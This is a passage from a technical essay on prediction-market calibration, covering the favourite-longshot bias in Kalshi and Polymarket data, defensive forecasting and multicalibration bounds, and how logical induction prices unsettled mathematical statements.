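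Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, also consider asking a single expert to recommend an option. For example, the network could pay the expert $10 if the show it airs succeeds. The expert would then earn an average of $8 by recommending X and only $1 by recommending Y, so the network doesn't need to choose at random. But the network doesn't learn either show's probability of success, and an expert who owns a stake in Y might still recommend it.

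A learning system that acts on its own prices is running a decision market. The price of an option it rejects can be wrong even if no heuristic is dishonest. Suppose every heuristic with much money gives show X a 5% chance of success. The network never airs X, so these heuristics never lose money on it, and their mistake can last forever. If the network airs X 5% of the time, any heuristic that correctly estimates its chance of success can take their money and correct the price.

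## How well calibrated are real prediction markets?

Newspapers now report prices from exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket as probabilities. This works only if the price is close to traders' average belief and that belief is close to how often such events happen.

### Does the price equal the average belief?

Among Kelly bettors, the price is the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) derives the price when traders instead care only about expected profit, have limited budgets and ignore their own effect on the price. Each trader then spends their whole budget on the side they think is underpriced.

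Suppose the rain contract costs 60 cents and the opposite contract costs 40 cents. Of every dollar bet, 60 cents comes from traders who put the chance of rain above 60%, and 40 cents comes from traders who put it below. The average belief, weighted by budget, could still be anywhere between 36% and 84%. It is near 36% (0.6 × 60%) if the first group thinks the chance is barely above 60% and the second is certain it will stay dry. It is near 84% (60% + 0.4 × 60%) if the first group is certain of rain and the second thinks the chance is just under 60%. In general, a price of p puts the average belief between p² and 2p − p². The range is narrower when p is close to 0 or 1. A price of 95 cents, for example, implies an average belief between about 90% and 99.8%.

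Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, call Manski's model a worst case. They modeled traders whose beliefs were spread evenly over ten percentage points and tried different degrees of risk aversion. The price was usually within about one percentage point of the average belief. The gap was larger when traders ignored risk, when beliefs varied more, and when the price was close to $0 or $1.

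On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of people thought Bush was more likely to win than John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed that traders' beliefs resembled the public's, then tried several utility functions and several shapes for the spread of beliefs. The average belief in a Bush win that fitted both facts was always between 54% and 59%, even when traders bet as Manski assumed. Manski's bounds are correct, but the price can be far from traders' average belief only if they are very divided.

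### Reading a calibration curve

A calibration curve shows prices on the horizontal axis and how often the event happens on the vertical axis. For a calibrated market, the curve is a diagonal line. In many betting markets, it is instead an S-shape that is below the diagonal at low prices and above it at high prices. This means that unlikely outcomes (long shots) cost too much and likely outcomes (favourites) cost too little, which economists call the favourite-longshot bias.

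A small gap on the calibration curve can mean a large loss for a bettor. A 5-cent contract that pays out 3% of the time is overpriced by only two percentage points, but its buyers lose 40% of their money on average. If the matching favourite costs 95 cents and wins 97% of the time, its buyers gain only about 2%.

Le summarises each curve with a slope. If the slope is b, and the market has no general lean towards yes or no, the true odds are the market's odds raised to the power b. A slope of 1 means the price is calibrated. If the slope is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, as in the favourite-longshot bias, and if it is below 1, they are too extreme. For example, a price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, but with a slope of 1.83, the true odds are about 4.7 to 1, or 83%.

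### The size of the errors

The table compares three large studies. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) covers Intrade, an early exchange, and uses markets that lasted about a month or more. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) uses Kalshi prices recorded once a day over the last ten days of trading. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers Polymarket trades up to March 2026.

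| | Data | Long shots | Favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page and Clemen | 1,787 markets, 512,612 trades | 20¢ contracts paid out 15.3% of the time | 80¢ contracts paid out 87.4% of the time |
| Bürgi and colleagues | 46,282 contracts, 313,972 prices | Buyers below 10¢ lost over 60% | Buyers above 50¢ made a small profit |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | 588 million trades | Buyers below 10¢ lost 19.3% | Buyers at 90¢ or more gained 0.8% |

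All three found the bias. The Kalshi and Polymarket losses are not directly comparable, because the Kalshi figure weights every recorded price equally and the Polymarket figure weights every dollar equally. However, Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz that did not find the bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange.

On Intrade, the bias was stronger for trades more than 100 days before settlement. Le studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025 and also found that Kalshi prices tend to be closer to 50 cents when settlement is further away. The next table uses Le's slopes for Kalshi to estimate the true chance of an event priced at 70 cents, ignoring any general lean towards yes or no.

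| | Last hour | 12–24 hours before | 2–7 days before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Weather | 64% | 68% | 73% | 76% |

Political prices were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points or less in every other subject. Political prices were also too close to 50 cents on Polymarket. Page and Clemen had found the same on Intrade, where political contracts priced at 80 cents paid out 92.8% of the time.

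Yet politics had the best Brier score of any subject in Le's data, 0.119, against 0.172 for weather. Its reliability penalty was the largest, at 0.024, but its resolution was also by far the highest. Correcting the political prices could in principle lower the score to about 0.095. Levy (2025), however, in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small language models to match Polymarket prices as if they were true probabilities, which would teach a model the market's bias along with its information.

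Bürgi and colleagues found less bias in politics than in most other subjects on Kalshi. The difference from Le's result may arise because Le gives more weight to large trades. In Kalshi's political markets, the slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract.

### Sorting trades with hindsight

Prices in the last few minutes of trading can look much less well calibrated than they are. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) analyzes 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games from March to May 2026. Hockey prices were almost perfectly calibrated between four hours and 30 minutes before trading ended. In the last ten minutes, teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won.

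Moshrefi suggests that traders with losing positions pay too much for the other side to limit their losses. That would make favourites too expensive, but in the data they were too cheap.

Part of the error probably comes from sorting trades by when the game ended, which nobody knew at the time. If a hockey team trailing by one goal ties the score late, the game goes to overtime, and the trades just before the comeback often fall outside the game's last ten minutes. The data for those minutes then contain too few comebacks, so the losing team's price looks too high even if it was accurate given what people knew at the time.

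Moshrefi also studied parlays, which are contracts that pay only if several teams all win. For games that should be nearly independent, a parlay's fair price is close to the product of the single-game prices. Even when the single-game prices were well calibrated, Kalshi's parlays cost more than this product, and the excess grew with the number of games.

### Many trades, few events

Suppose traders buy 10,000 contracts on one candidate at 60 cents, and the candidate wins. The data now contain 10,000 successes at 60 cents, all from one election. Contracts on different states in the same election also tend to succeed or fail together.

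Page and Clemen dealt with this by grouping related markets into 597 competitions, such as all the contracts on one Senate race. They estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole competitions instead of single trades. Le found that grouping trades by event made the standard errors about 50 times as large as treating every trade as independent. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, 2,500 trades carried roughly as much information as one independent trade. Le estimates that about half of the variation in slopes across subjects, horizons and trade sizes is noise, so small differences in the second table mean little.

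Grouping contracts by event can change the direction of a result. On Polymarket, long shots lost 6.3% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted every contract equally, but gained 4.1% when they combined the contracts on each event and counted every event equally. For example, if one event has a single long shot that returns a 10% profit and another has nine that each lose 10%, the average return is −8% per contract but zero per event. On Polymarket, events with many contracts tended to have worse returns on long shots. The 19.3% loss per dollar is also uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The evidence that Polymarket's long shots are overpriced is therefore weaker than one might expect from the number of trades.

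### Opposite errors that cancel

If political events priced at 70 cents happen 80% of the time, and an equal number of weather events at the same price happen 60% of the time, the combined data look perfectly calibrated even though the market underprices the political events and overprices the weather events.

Le found that political contracts as a whole were close to calibrated between one and three hours before trading closed, with a slope of 0.93. But the slope was 1.81 for contracts on the Electoral College, whose prices were much too close to 50 cents. For a small group of contracts on the Biden administration it was −0.14, so higher-priced contracts were slightly less likely to pay out.

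Errors can also vary with price and time to settlement within a single subject. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) examined contracts on daily maximum temperatures. Long shots were too expensive mainly when settlement was far off. In the last 1 to 12 hours, favourites were too expensive, and this error was nearly ten times as large. A simple statistical correction did not significantly improve the forecasts, so a record of past errors doesn't always make them easy to fix.

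### Why long shots cost too much

Limited budgets can produce the bias even when the average belief is correct. In Manski's model, if beliefs are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, the average is 80% but the price is only 71 cents. At that price, a dollar buys more contracts against the event than for it, so a few pessimists can balance many optimists. This effect depends on traders staking everything they have. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that very cautious traders push prices the other way. They found signs of this in American football, where market prices were further from 50 cents than the average forecast in a contest with about 1,300 entrants per game.

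Page and Clemen attribute the bias on distant events to the cost of tying up money. Suppose traders value $1.10 at settlement the same as $1 today, and a contract paying $1 if the favourite wins costs 80 cents. Traders will buy it only if they think the favourite's chance is above 88%, but will bet against it if they think the chance is below 78%. More buyers than sellers are likely to drop out, which lowers the price. This explanation fits the larger errors at long horizons, but it can't explain why Bürgi and colleagues still found the bias on the last day of trading.

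Traders may also overestimate small probabilities. Bürgi and colleagues built a model of Kalshi in which the average belief is 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so traders on average give an event with a 5% probability about a 9% chance. The model fits the returns of both "makers", who post offers, and "takers", who accept them. On average, makers lost about 10% per contract and takers about 31%. Without the misjudgement, the model predicts that makers would profit most on cheap contracts, but they lost money on them.

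*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) found from 41.6 million Kalshi trades that traders bet too heavily on "yes" in markets that mostly settle as "no". They may enjoy betting on long shots, or they may misjudge the odds. If they enjoy it, that taste isn't confined to a small group of unusually bad bettors. On Polymarket, the 10% of accounts with the strongest habit of buying long shots made 26.6% of the next month's purchases of low-priced contracts, but their returns were similar to those of other buyers.

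Fees make long shots an even worse purchase. During the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged takers 7 cents × p(1 − p) per contract, where p is the price in dollars. Before rounding, the fee is a third of a cent on a contract priced at either 5 or 95 cents, which adds 6.7% to the cost of the long shot but only 0.35% to that of the favourite. But fees can't be the main cause of the bias, because it appears before fees on Kalshi and in Polymarket markets without reported fees.

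### Would a market of programs make the same mistakes?

In both human markets and markets of heuristics, traders with different beliefs and limited wealth set the price, and the more accurate traders tend to gain money. But people leave some profitable bets unmade. Makers who bought Kalshi contracts at 50 cents or more earned an average of 2.6%, often within days. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that the markets were too small to attract professional investors, that the bets were too risky, or that few people knew about the bias. A program that uses Kelly betting would bet despite the risk. If a 90-cent contract returns 2.6% on average, its true chance of paying out is about 92.3%, and a Kelly bettor using that probability would spend 23% of its wealth on the contract.

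Human markets also keep receiving new money. A steady supply of new gamblers could keep long shots overpriced, much as nightly top-ups let the manipulator in the rain market hold the price at 75 cents. This probably explains only part of the overpricing on Polymarket, because Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that traders at every level of experience lost money on long shots.

The designer of a market of programs can refuse new money, charge no fees and use programs that have no taste for gambling. These choices would remove several likely causes of the favourite-longshot bias, but not errors that all the heuristics share.

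## Can bets against miscalibration force a forecaster to be calibrated?

When all the heuristics in a market share an error, none of them will bet against it. A designer could add traders that compare past prices with outcomes. If it has rained on more than 30% of the days when the price was near 30 cents, these traders buy rain contracts the next time the price is in that range. Since the 1980s, statisticians and game theorists have studied whether bets like these can keep a forecaster calibrated whatever the weather.

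### Why every fixed rule can fail

Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated, but Oakes (1985) showed that no fixed rule for turning past outcomes into forecasts is calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. Anyone who knows the rule can work out tomorrow's forecast in advance and choose a different chance of rain. In Oakes's construction, the chance of rain never equals the forecast. It is 50 percentage points above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and otherwise it is 100% minus the forecast. For example, the chance of rain is 80% when the forecast is 30%, and 30% when the forecast is 70%.

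*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes a simpler construction of Dawid's, where it rains if the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and the errors for any given forecast value all have the same sign, so they never cancel.

Theorists measure this failure by the calibration error. For each distinct forecast, they take the gap between the actual and expected number of wet days, then add up the gaps. If it rains on 110 of 200 days with a 70% forecast, those days add 30 to the error, because the expected number was 140. In Dawid's weather, the error after T days is at least T/2. A market of programs that never randomise is also a fixed rule, so some sequence of weather makes it miscalibrated in the same way.

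### Forecasting at random

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated by randomising, even when an adversary picks the weather. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but must choose tomorrow's weather before seeing tomorrow's forecast. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between forecasting 49% and 51%, the adversary can't arrange for rain on exactly the 49% days. Their forecaster needs no knowledge of the weather, and its average calibration error per day goes to zero against any adversary.

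Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, credit Sergiu Hart with a short proof. It starts with an easier game, in which the adversary must announce tomorrow's chance of rain before the forecaster speaks. The forecaster repeats that chance, rounded to a multiple of 1/N. This leaves two sources of error:

- Rounding adds at most 1/N a day, or T/N in total.
- Luck adds about √(T/N) at each of the N forecasts, or √(NT) in total, if the forecaster uses them equally often.

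The two sources are equal when N is T^(1/3), and each then contributes T^(2/3). Over a million days, the forecaster would use about 100 different forecasts, and each source would contribute roughly 10,000, or 0.01 a day. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that a forecaster who may randomise can do as well without the announcement. The proof shows that such a strategy exists but doesn't specify it.

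### Tests that change gradually

Tiny changes to forecasts can greatly change ordinary calibration error. In *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, Ji and Gu (2026) consider a forecaster who says 50% every day while it rains on half the days, so the error is zero. If the forecaster adds a different tiny amount to each forecast, no two days share a forecast, and the error rises to about half the number of days, even though the forecasts are as useful as before.

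A gentler test gives nearly equal weight to nearly equal forecasts, so an error at 49.9% can cancel one at 50.1%. A forecaster can pass tests like this without randomising. According to *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (Perchet, 2013), Sham Kakade and Foster found one version of this result, and a group including Vovk, Takemura and Shafer independently found another. The second group's method is easy to derive as a betting game.

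### Defensive forecasting for one event

Each evening, a sceptic announces how many rain contracts it will buy at every possible price m. Call this number S(m), with negative numbers for sales. The order must be continuous in the price, so a tiny change in m can't make it jump. The forecaster then names a price, which is also its forecast. Let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The sceptic's capital changes by:

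S(m) × (y − m)

The forecaster chooses the price as follows:

- If S(m) is zero at some price, choose that price. The sceptic doesn't trade.
- If S(m) is positive at every price, choose $1. The sceptic pays $1 for contracts that can't pay more than $1.
- If S(m) is negative at every price, choose zero. The sceptic gives contracts away and may have to pay out on them.

A continuous function that is never zero has the same sign everywhere, so one of the three cases always applies. The sceptic's capital therefore never grows, even if an adversary picks the weather after seeing the price. A computer can find a suitable price by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

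This search is easy because the event has only two outcomes. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, showed that a fast method for many outcomes would quickly find approximate Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player can gain much by changing only their own strategy. They think such a method is unlikely to exist.

### Enforcing calibration at 30%

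A sceptic can use this game to check one part of the forecaster's record. Let v(m) be a weight that is 1 at 30 cents and falls steadily to zero at 25 and 35 cents. A sceptic with capital K buys εv(m)K contracts, where ε is a small number. Each day then multiplies its capital by:

1 + εv(m)(y − m)

If it rains too often on days with a price near 30 cents, these factors compound and the sceptic grows rich. Suppose its capital can never exceed C times what it started with. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + x) is at least x − x² when x is between −½ and ½, gives:

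average of (y − m) ≤ ln C/(εn) + ε

The average weights each day by v(m), and n is the sum of the weights. The left-hand side is how much the frequency of rain exceeds the forecasts near 30%.

A forecaster could evade one such sceptic by never saying 30%. So suppose there are 100 sceptics with $1 each, a buyer and a seller at each of 50 price levels, with ranges that overlap and cover every price. Their combined order is still continuous, so the forecaster can keep their combined capital from rising above $100. No sceptic's capital can fall below zero, so none can have more than $100, and C is 100. With ε at 0.02 and n at 10,000, the frequency of rain near 30% can exceed the forecasts by at most 4.3 percentage points. The same limit applies in the other direction because of the seller at 30%. With more days and a smaller ε, the limit can be as close to zero as the designer likes.

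Vovk and colleagues simplify the combined order for very small ε. It becomes roughly proportional to the sum of all past errors, y − m, with more weight on errors made at nearby prices. Suppose the forecaster has said 30% on ten days, five of them wet, and 40% on ten days, two of them wet. Its errors sum to +2 at 30% and −2 at 40%. The sceptics would buy near 30 cents and sell near 40 cents. Their orders cancel at 35 cents, so the next forecast is 35%, which is also the overall frequency of rain on the 20 days.

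In a simulation, an event had a 50% chance of happening in each of 1,000 rounds, and the method's forecasts nearly matched the event's frequency so far. The event then stopped happening for 1,000 rounds, and the forecasts fell fairly quickly. When the event began happening every round, the forecasts rose again but stayed near 50% for a while on the way up.

In Dawid's weather example, the forecasts approach 50%. It rains on days when the forecast is slightly below 50% and stays dry on the others. A test that separated 49.999% from 50.001% would reveal the miscalibration, but nobody who measures prices with limited precision could detect it.

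A forecaster who must also pass the ordinary test can round at random. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, give a simplified version of Kakade and Foster's method. On a grid of five-point steps, for example, a forecast of 72% becomes 70% with probability 0.6 and 75% with probability 0.4. With the right grid, this achieves the T^(2/3) rate. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, showed that the randomised method follows from the continuous one if the forecaster first smooths the sceptic's bets to make them continuous.

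Publishing a randomised forecast too early can undo its advantage, because people may react to it. Foster and Hart point out in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) that deterministic methods stay calibrated even if everyone sees the forecast before acting. Such a method would therefore stay calibrated for the banks whose customers panic at a high price, but it might settle on the price at which most banks fail, since that price is calibrated too.

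### Traders that read the price

The sceptic near 30 cents is a Kelly bettor in disguise. The formula for Kelly stakes, w(p − m)/[m(1 − m)], gives exactly the sceptic's bet if the trader's belief is:

p = m + εv(m)m(1 − m)

It takes the market's price as its starting point and adjusts it slightly. Call such a trader a corrector. The wealth-weighted market can include correctors, but its price now affects some of the beliefs that determine it. If pᵢ(m) is what trader i believes when the price is m, the price must satisfy:

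m = w₁p₁(m) + w₂p₂(m) + …

If beliefs change continuously with the price, a solution always exists. The right-hand side is at least 0 when m is 0 and at most 1 when m is 1, so the two sides must be equal for some m from 0 to 1.

Once the price is set, wealth changes by the same ratios as before, so the market's total log loss still exceeds any trader's by at most ln(1/wᵢ), even if that trader adjusts its belief to the price. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, proved this for traders with equal starting wealth. He calls traders who adjust to the price "second-guessing" experts, and his example is one who corrects a person whose forecasts are too close to 0% or 100%. Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues (2010), in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, report that defensive forecasting gives the same predictions as an older method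 of combining experts when the experts ignore the price.

A corrector can never own more than the whole market, so the inequality for the sceptics applies to it, with C equal to one divided by its starting share. A Kelly market therefore becomes calibrated under gradual tests once it contains, at every price level, correctors in both directions with suitably small values of ε.

This fixes the market in which it rained on every odd day but the price stayed near 75 cents. Suppose the corrector for that price has ε = ½ and 1% of the wealth. Each wet day at 75 cents multiplies its wealth by 1.125. After 40 such days it would own more than the entire market, which is impossible, so the price must leave 75 cents before then. The price can only rise, into the range of the next corrector, and so on towards $1. Correctors would also push up the price that settled at 30 cents in a town where it rains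 on 60% of days.

Correctors reduce the market's accuracy very little. If the designer gives them 10% of the starting wealth, the limit on how far the market's total log loss can exceed any other trader's rises by ln(1/0.9), about 0.11, however long the market runs.

### A mixture that contains its own corrections

The designer of a Kelly market has to add the correctors by hand. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a predictor that includes them automatically. Solomonoff induction is an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that mixes an enormous class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is specified by a program, and shorter programs get more initial weight. In market terms, a hypothesis with a 20-bit program starts with about a millionth of the wealth, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most about 14 nats.

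The programs in the ordinary mixture can't compute its forecasts, so a program that takes the mixture's forecast and raises it slightly near 30% isn't guaranteed to be among the hypotheses. Kusum gives every program access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that use the same device. The oracle may answer at random in borderline cases, which prevents contradictions. The mixture is then one of its own hypotheses, and so is every revision of its forecasts that a program can produce.

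Kusum's calibration proof uses the same corrections as the sceptics. For every rational ε up to ½, the mixture contains a corrected version of itself, and the mixture's total log loss can't be much higher than that version's. The mixture's average error near any given forecast must therefore end up no larger than ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the average error goes to zero. This holds on every sequence of outcomes, provided the total weight of the forecasts under test grows without limit.

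Kusum's mixture can also learn rules that cover only some days. Suppose the weather on every even day repeats the previous day's, while the weather on odd days follows no computable pattern. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that the ordinary Solomonoff mixture can fail to learn this rule. Kusum's mixture succeeds because it contains a hypothesis that applies the rule on even days and copies the mixture's own forecast on odd ones. In a market, that hypothesis would be a trader who bets only on even days.

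No real computer can run this predictor, and the calibration theorem doesn't specify how many days the predictor needs to become calibrated. The theorem does show that the correctors are ordinary hypotheses, as long as the hypothesis class is rich enough to describe its own forecasts.

### How fast the error can shrink

The table gives bounds on ordinary calibration error over T days. The last column shows the average error per day over a million days, ignoring constant factors.

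| | Bound | Error per day |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable: Foster and Vohra, 1998 | T^(2/3) | 0.0100 |
| Achievable: Dai and Fishelson, 2026 | T^0.66294 | 0.0095 |
| Unavoidable: independent coin tosses | T^0.5 | 0.0010 |
| Unavoidable: Qiao and Valiant, 2020 | T^0.528 | 0.0015 |
| Unavoidable: Dagan and colleagues, 2024 | T^0.54389 | 0.0018 |

Foster and Vohra's rate was the best known for over two decades, until Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) improved on it in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, though they didn't say by how much. Dai and Fishelson (2026) found the first explicit exponent below 2/3 in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) addresses how to achieve such a rate with an efficient algorithm.

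These forecasters improve on honest rounding by sometimes giving a forecast they know to be wrong. Suppose it has rained too often on days with a 70% forecast. On a day when the true chance is 60%, the forecaster can say 70%, which tends to bring the frequency of rain on 70% days back toward 70%. This improves the calibration score but makes that day's forecast worse, so a small gain in the exponent should matter little to a designer who cares about accuracy.

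For gradual tests, the lowest achievable error grows as √T. Perdomo and Recht show that simple defensive forecasting keeps the error below √(2T), or about 0.0014 a day over a million days. Ji and Gu proved that no forecaster can improve on the √T rate. Coin tosses aren't enough to prove this, because a forecaster can offset past bad luck with slightly biased forecasts. Ji and Gu's adversary makes such corrections harder by setting a higher chance of rain the more rain has exceeded the forecasts. If the total gap reaches √T/3, the adversary makes every remaining day wet, so the gap can never close. It does the reverse if there has been less rain than forecast.

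### Multicalibration

A corrector can base its bets on more than the price. One might bet when the price is near 30 cents, but only on days after rain, and another only when air pressure is falling. Separate correctors for politics and weather would profit even if the two subjects' errors cancelled out in the combined record.

Computer scientists call the resulting guarantee multicalibration. In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defined it as calibration within every group in a collection, where the groups can overlap. A forecaster's multicalibration error is its calibration error in the group where that error is largest. In later versions, the groups can depend on the forecast as well as on the circumstances.

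Adding groups raises the error bound slowly. Known methods achieve an error of about T^(2/3) × √(ln G) for G groups, up to logarithmic factors in T, so going from a thousand groups to a million raises the bound by only about 40%. The Kelly market has a similar advantage, because its bound depends only on the logarithm of a corrector's starting share.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the T^(2/3) rate is the best possible in general, even with three groups. In its construction, the forecaster knows each day's true chance of rain. One group contains the days when the forecast is well above that chance, another the days when it is well below, and the third all other days. Forecasting 70% when the true chance is 60% counts as an error in the first group, so the forecaster can't use such forecasts to offset its errors on other days. If there are only a few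 fixed groups and they depend on circumstances, not on the forecast, multicalibration is no harder than ordinary calibration, apart from a constant factor. With three overlapping groups, for example, the forecaster can run a separate calibrated method for each of the eight possible combinations.

### Does calibration require any knowledge?

If a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather, calibration seems to be poor evidence of knowledge. Perdomo and Recht agree that, beyond giving forecasts a shared interpretation, "calibration doesn't mean much". For example, suppose a test only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster can pass it by saying 100% after every wet day and 0% after every dry one, because the number of days with a 100% forecast never differs from the number of wet days by more than one.

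A forecaster can pass some calibration tests without looking at the outcomes. Suppose it must name a temperature each day so that the actual temperature is lower on 90% of days. It can name 1,000 degrees on nine days out of ten and minus 1,000 on the tenth, and the actual temperature will be below its forecast exactly 90% of the time.

Richer tests rule out these tricks. Suppose it rains on 80% of days when air pressure is falling and on 20% of other days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. If the tests check each kind of day separately, a forecaster must average about 80% on the first kind and 20% on the second to pass. It can learn these numbers from its past errors without a theory of the weather, but it has to know whether the pressure is falling. If the tests divided days finely enough to separate them by their true chance of rain, the forecaster would have to forecast that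 chance.

So the knowledge has to come from whoever chooses the tests, or from heuristics that already forecast well. Correctors that use only the price can make it more reliable, but they can't distinguish wet days from dry ones that had the same price. Dividing the days into finer groups can separate them, but each group contains fewer days, so the forecaster takes longer to become calibrated within it. These guarantees also apply to the accumulated record, so if the climate changes tomorrow, the forecasts may be badly wrong until enough new errors build up.

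The forecaster also has to learn each outcome before making the next forecast, and even Dawid's result depends on this. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a coherent forecaster who lacks this feedback needn't expect to be calibrated. In a market, a corrector who bets against an error isn't paid until the contracts settle, and is never paid if they don't. The price can therefore stay miscalibrated for years if settlement takes that long.

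## How does logical induction set its prices?

Contracts on mathematical statements can take any amount of time to settle, and some never do. A learning system might need a probability that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 before it has calculated the digit. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs a market on such statements. The traders are programs, and a theorem prover supplies new results each day. Until a contract settles, its price serves as the system's probability for the statement.

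### Why coherence is too much to ask

Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. A mathematical truth follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfectly coherent forecaster must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. Philosophers and statisticians have known about this problem since at least 1950.

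In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no program computes coherent probabilities that give every theorem of arithmetic a probability of 1. If one did, a second program could go through all arithmetical statements in order and accept either each statement or its negation, choosing one that had a positive joint probability with everything accepted so far. This would give a consistent answer to every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

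A program can approach coherent probabilities by revising its numbers forever. Mercier and colleagues find this unsatisfying because nobody can tell how close the current numbers are to the final ones. A system can also converge on the right prices for theorems without forecasting anything, by pricing every statement at zero and raising the price to $1 when a proof arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore wanted a requirement on the prices before they converge.

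### Valuing bets that may never settle

The logical induction market has a deductive process, a program that publishes a finite list of proved statements each day and never withdraws one. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) points out that a market whose contracts pay $1 when a proof appears would only forecast whether a statement will be proved. If the axioms can't settle a statement, the contracts on it and its negation would both be worthless, even though their prices should sum to $1.

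Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings in every world that is still plausible. In a world, each statement is labeled true or false. The world is plausible on day n if its labels obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agree with everything proved so far. Suppose a trader buys ten contracts on statement A at 20 cents and ten on statement B at 30 cents, spending $5. The deductive process then publishes "A or B", though it will never prove either statement on its own.

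| | Trader's gain before the proof | Trader's gain after the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | $15 | $15 |
| Only one true | $5 | $5 |
| Neither true | −$5 | no longer plausible |

After the proof, the trader is at least $5 ahead in every plausible world, even though neither contract will ever settle.

A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how much it can lose but no limit to how much it can gain, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one contract a day. It risks a few dollars before the proof appears and gains 50 cents a day from then on, so it exploits the market.

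A trader can exploit the market even if its gains are unlimited only in some plausible worlds. Suppose the axioms can't settle a statement but its price sinks towards zero. A trader can buy one contract on it at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. It never spends more than $1, yet it collects an unlimited number of contracts, and a world where they all pay out remains plausible. This counts as exploitation, so the price has to stay above some fixed positive amount. The same reasoning applied to sales shows that it also has to stay some fixed amount below $1.

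Under the logical induction criterion, no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if its computing time on day n is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that meets the criterion. The choice of polynomial time isn't essential. A market that allowed only faster traders would take less computation to run, but its prices would reflect fewer patterns.

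### Budgets, weights and prices

Each day, a trader submits a rule that sets how many contracts it will buy or sell at every possible list of prices. The orders must vary continuously with the prices, as the sceptic's did in defensive forecasting. The algorithm has all of these rules before it chooses the prices.

The first component, called the Budgeter, makes sure that a trader with a budget of b dollars can't lose more than b in any plausible world. It multiplies the trader's order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of:

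1 / max(1, loss / money left)

Here "loss" is what today's order would lose in that world, and "money left" is b plus the trader's gains so far in that world. The Budgeter leaves an order unchanged if the trader can afford it, and otherwise scales it down until the trader can. If the unscaled orders have ever put the trader b dollars down in a plausible world, the Budgeter cancels all the trader's later orders.

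TradingFirm then adds up the orders of all efficiently computable traders. To list them, it pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and ignores any program that runs over its limit. Trader k enters on day k, so the firm handles finitely many traders each day. Since nobody knows in advance how much a good trader will have to risk, the firm includes a copy of each one with every whole-dollar budget:

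firm's order = sum over all k and b of 2^(−k−b) × (order of trader k with budget b)

Copies with very large budgets all place the same orders, so a computer can calculate this infinite sum. The weights also limit the firm's total loss to $2, even if every copy loses its whole budget, because the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2.

MarketMaker looks for prices at which the firm can't make money. To show that they exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a map that adjusts the price of each statement the firm trades:

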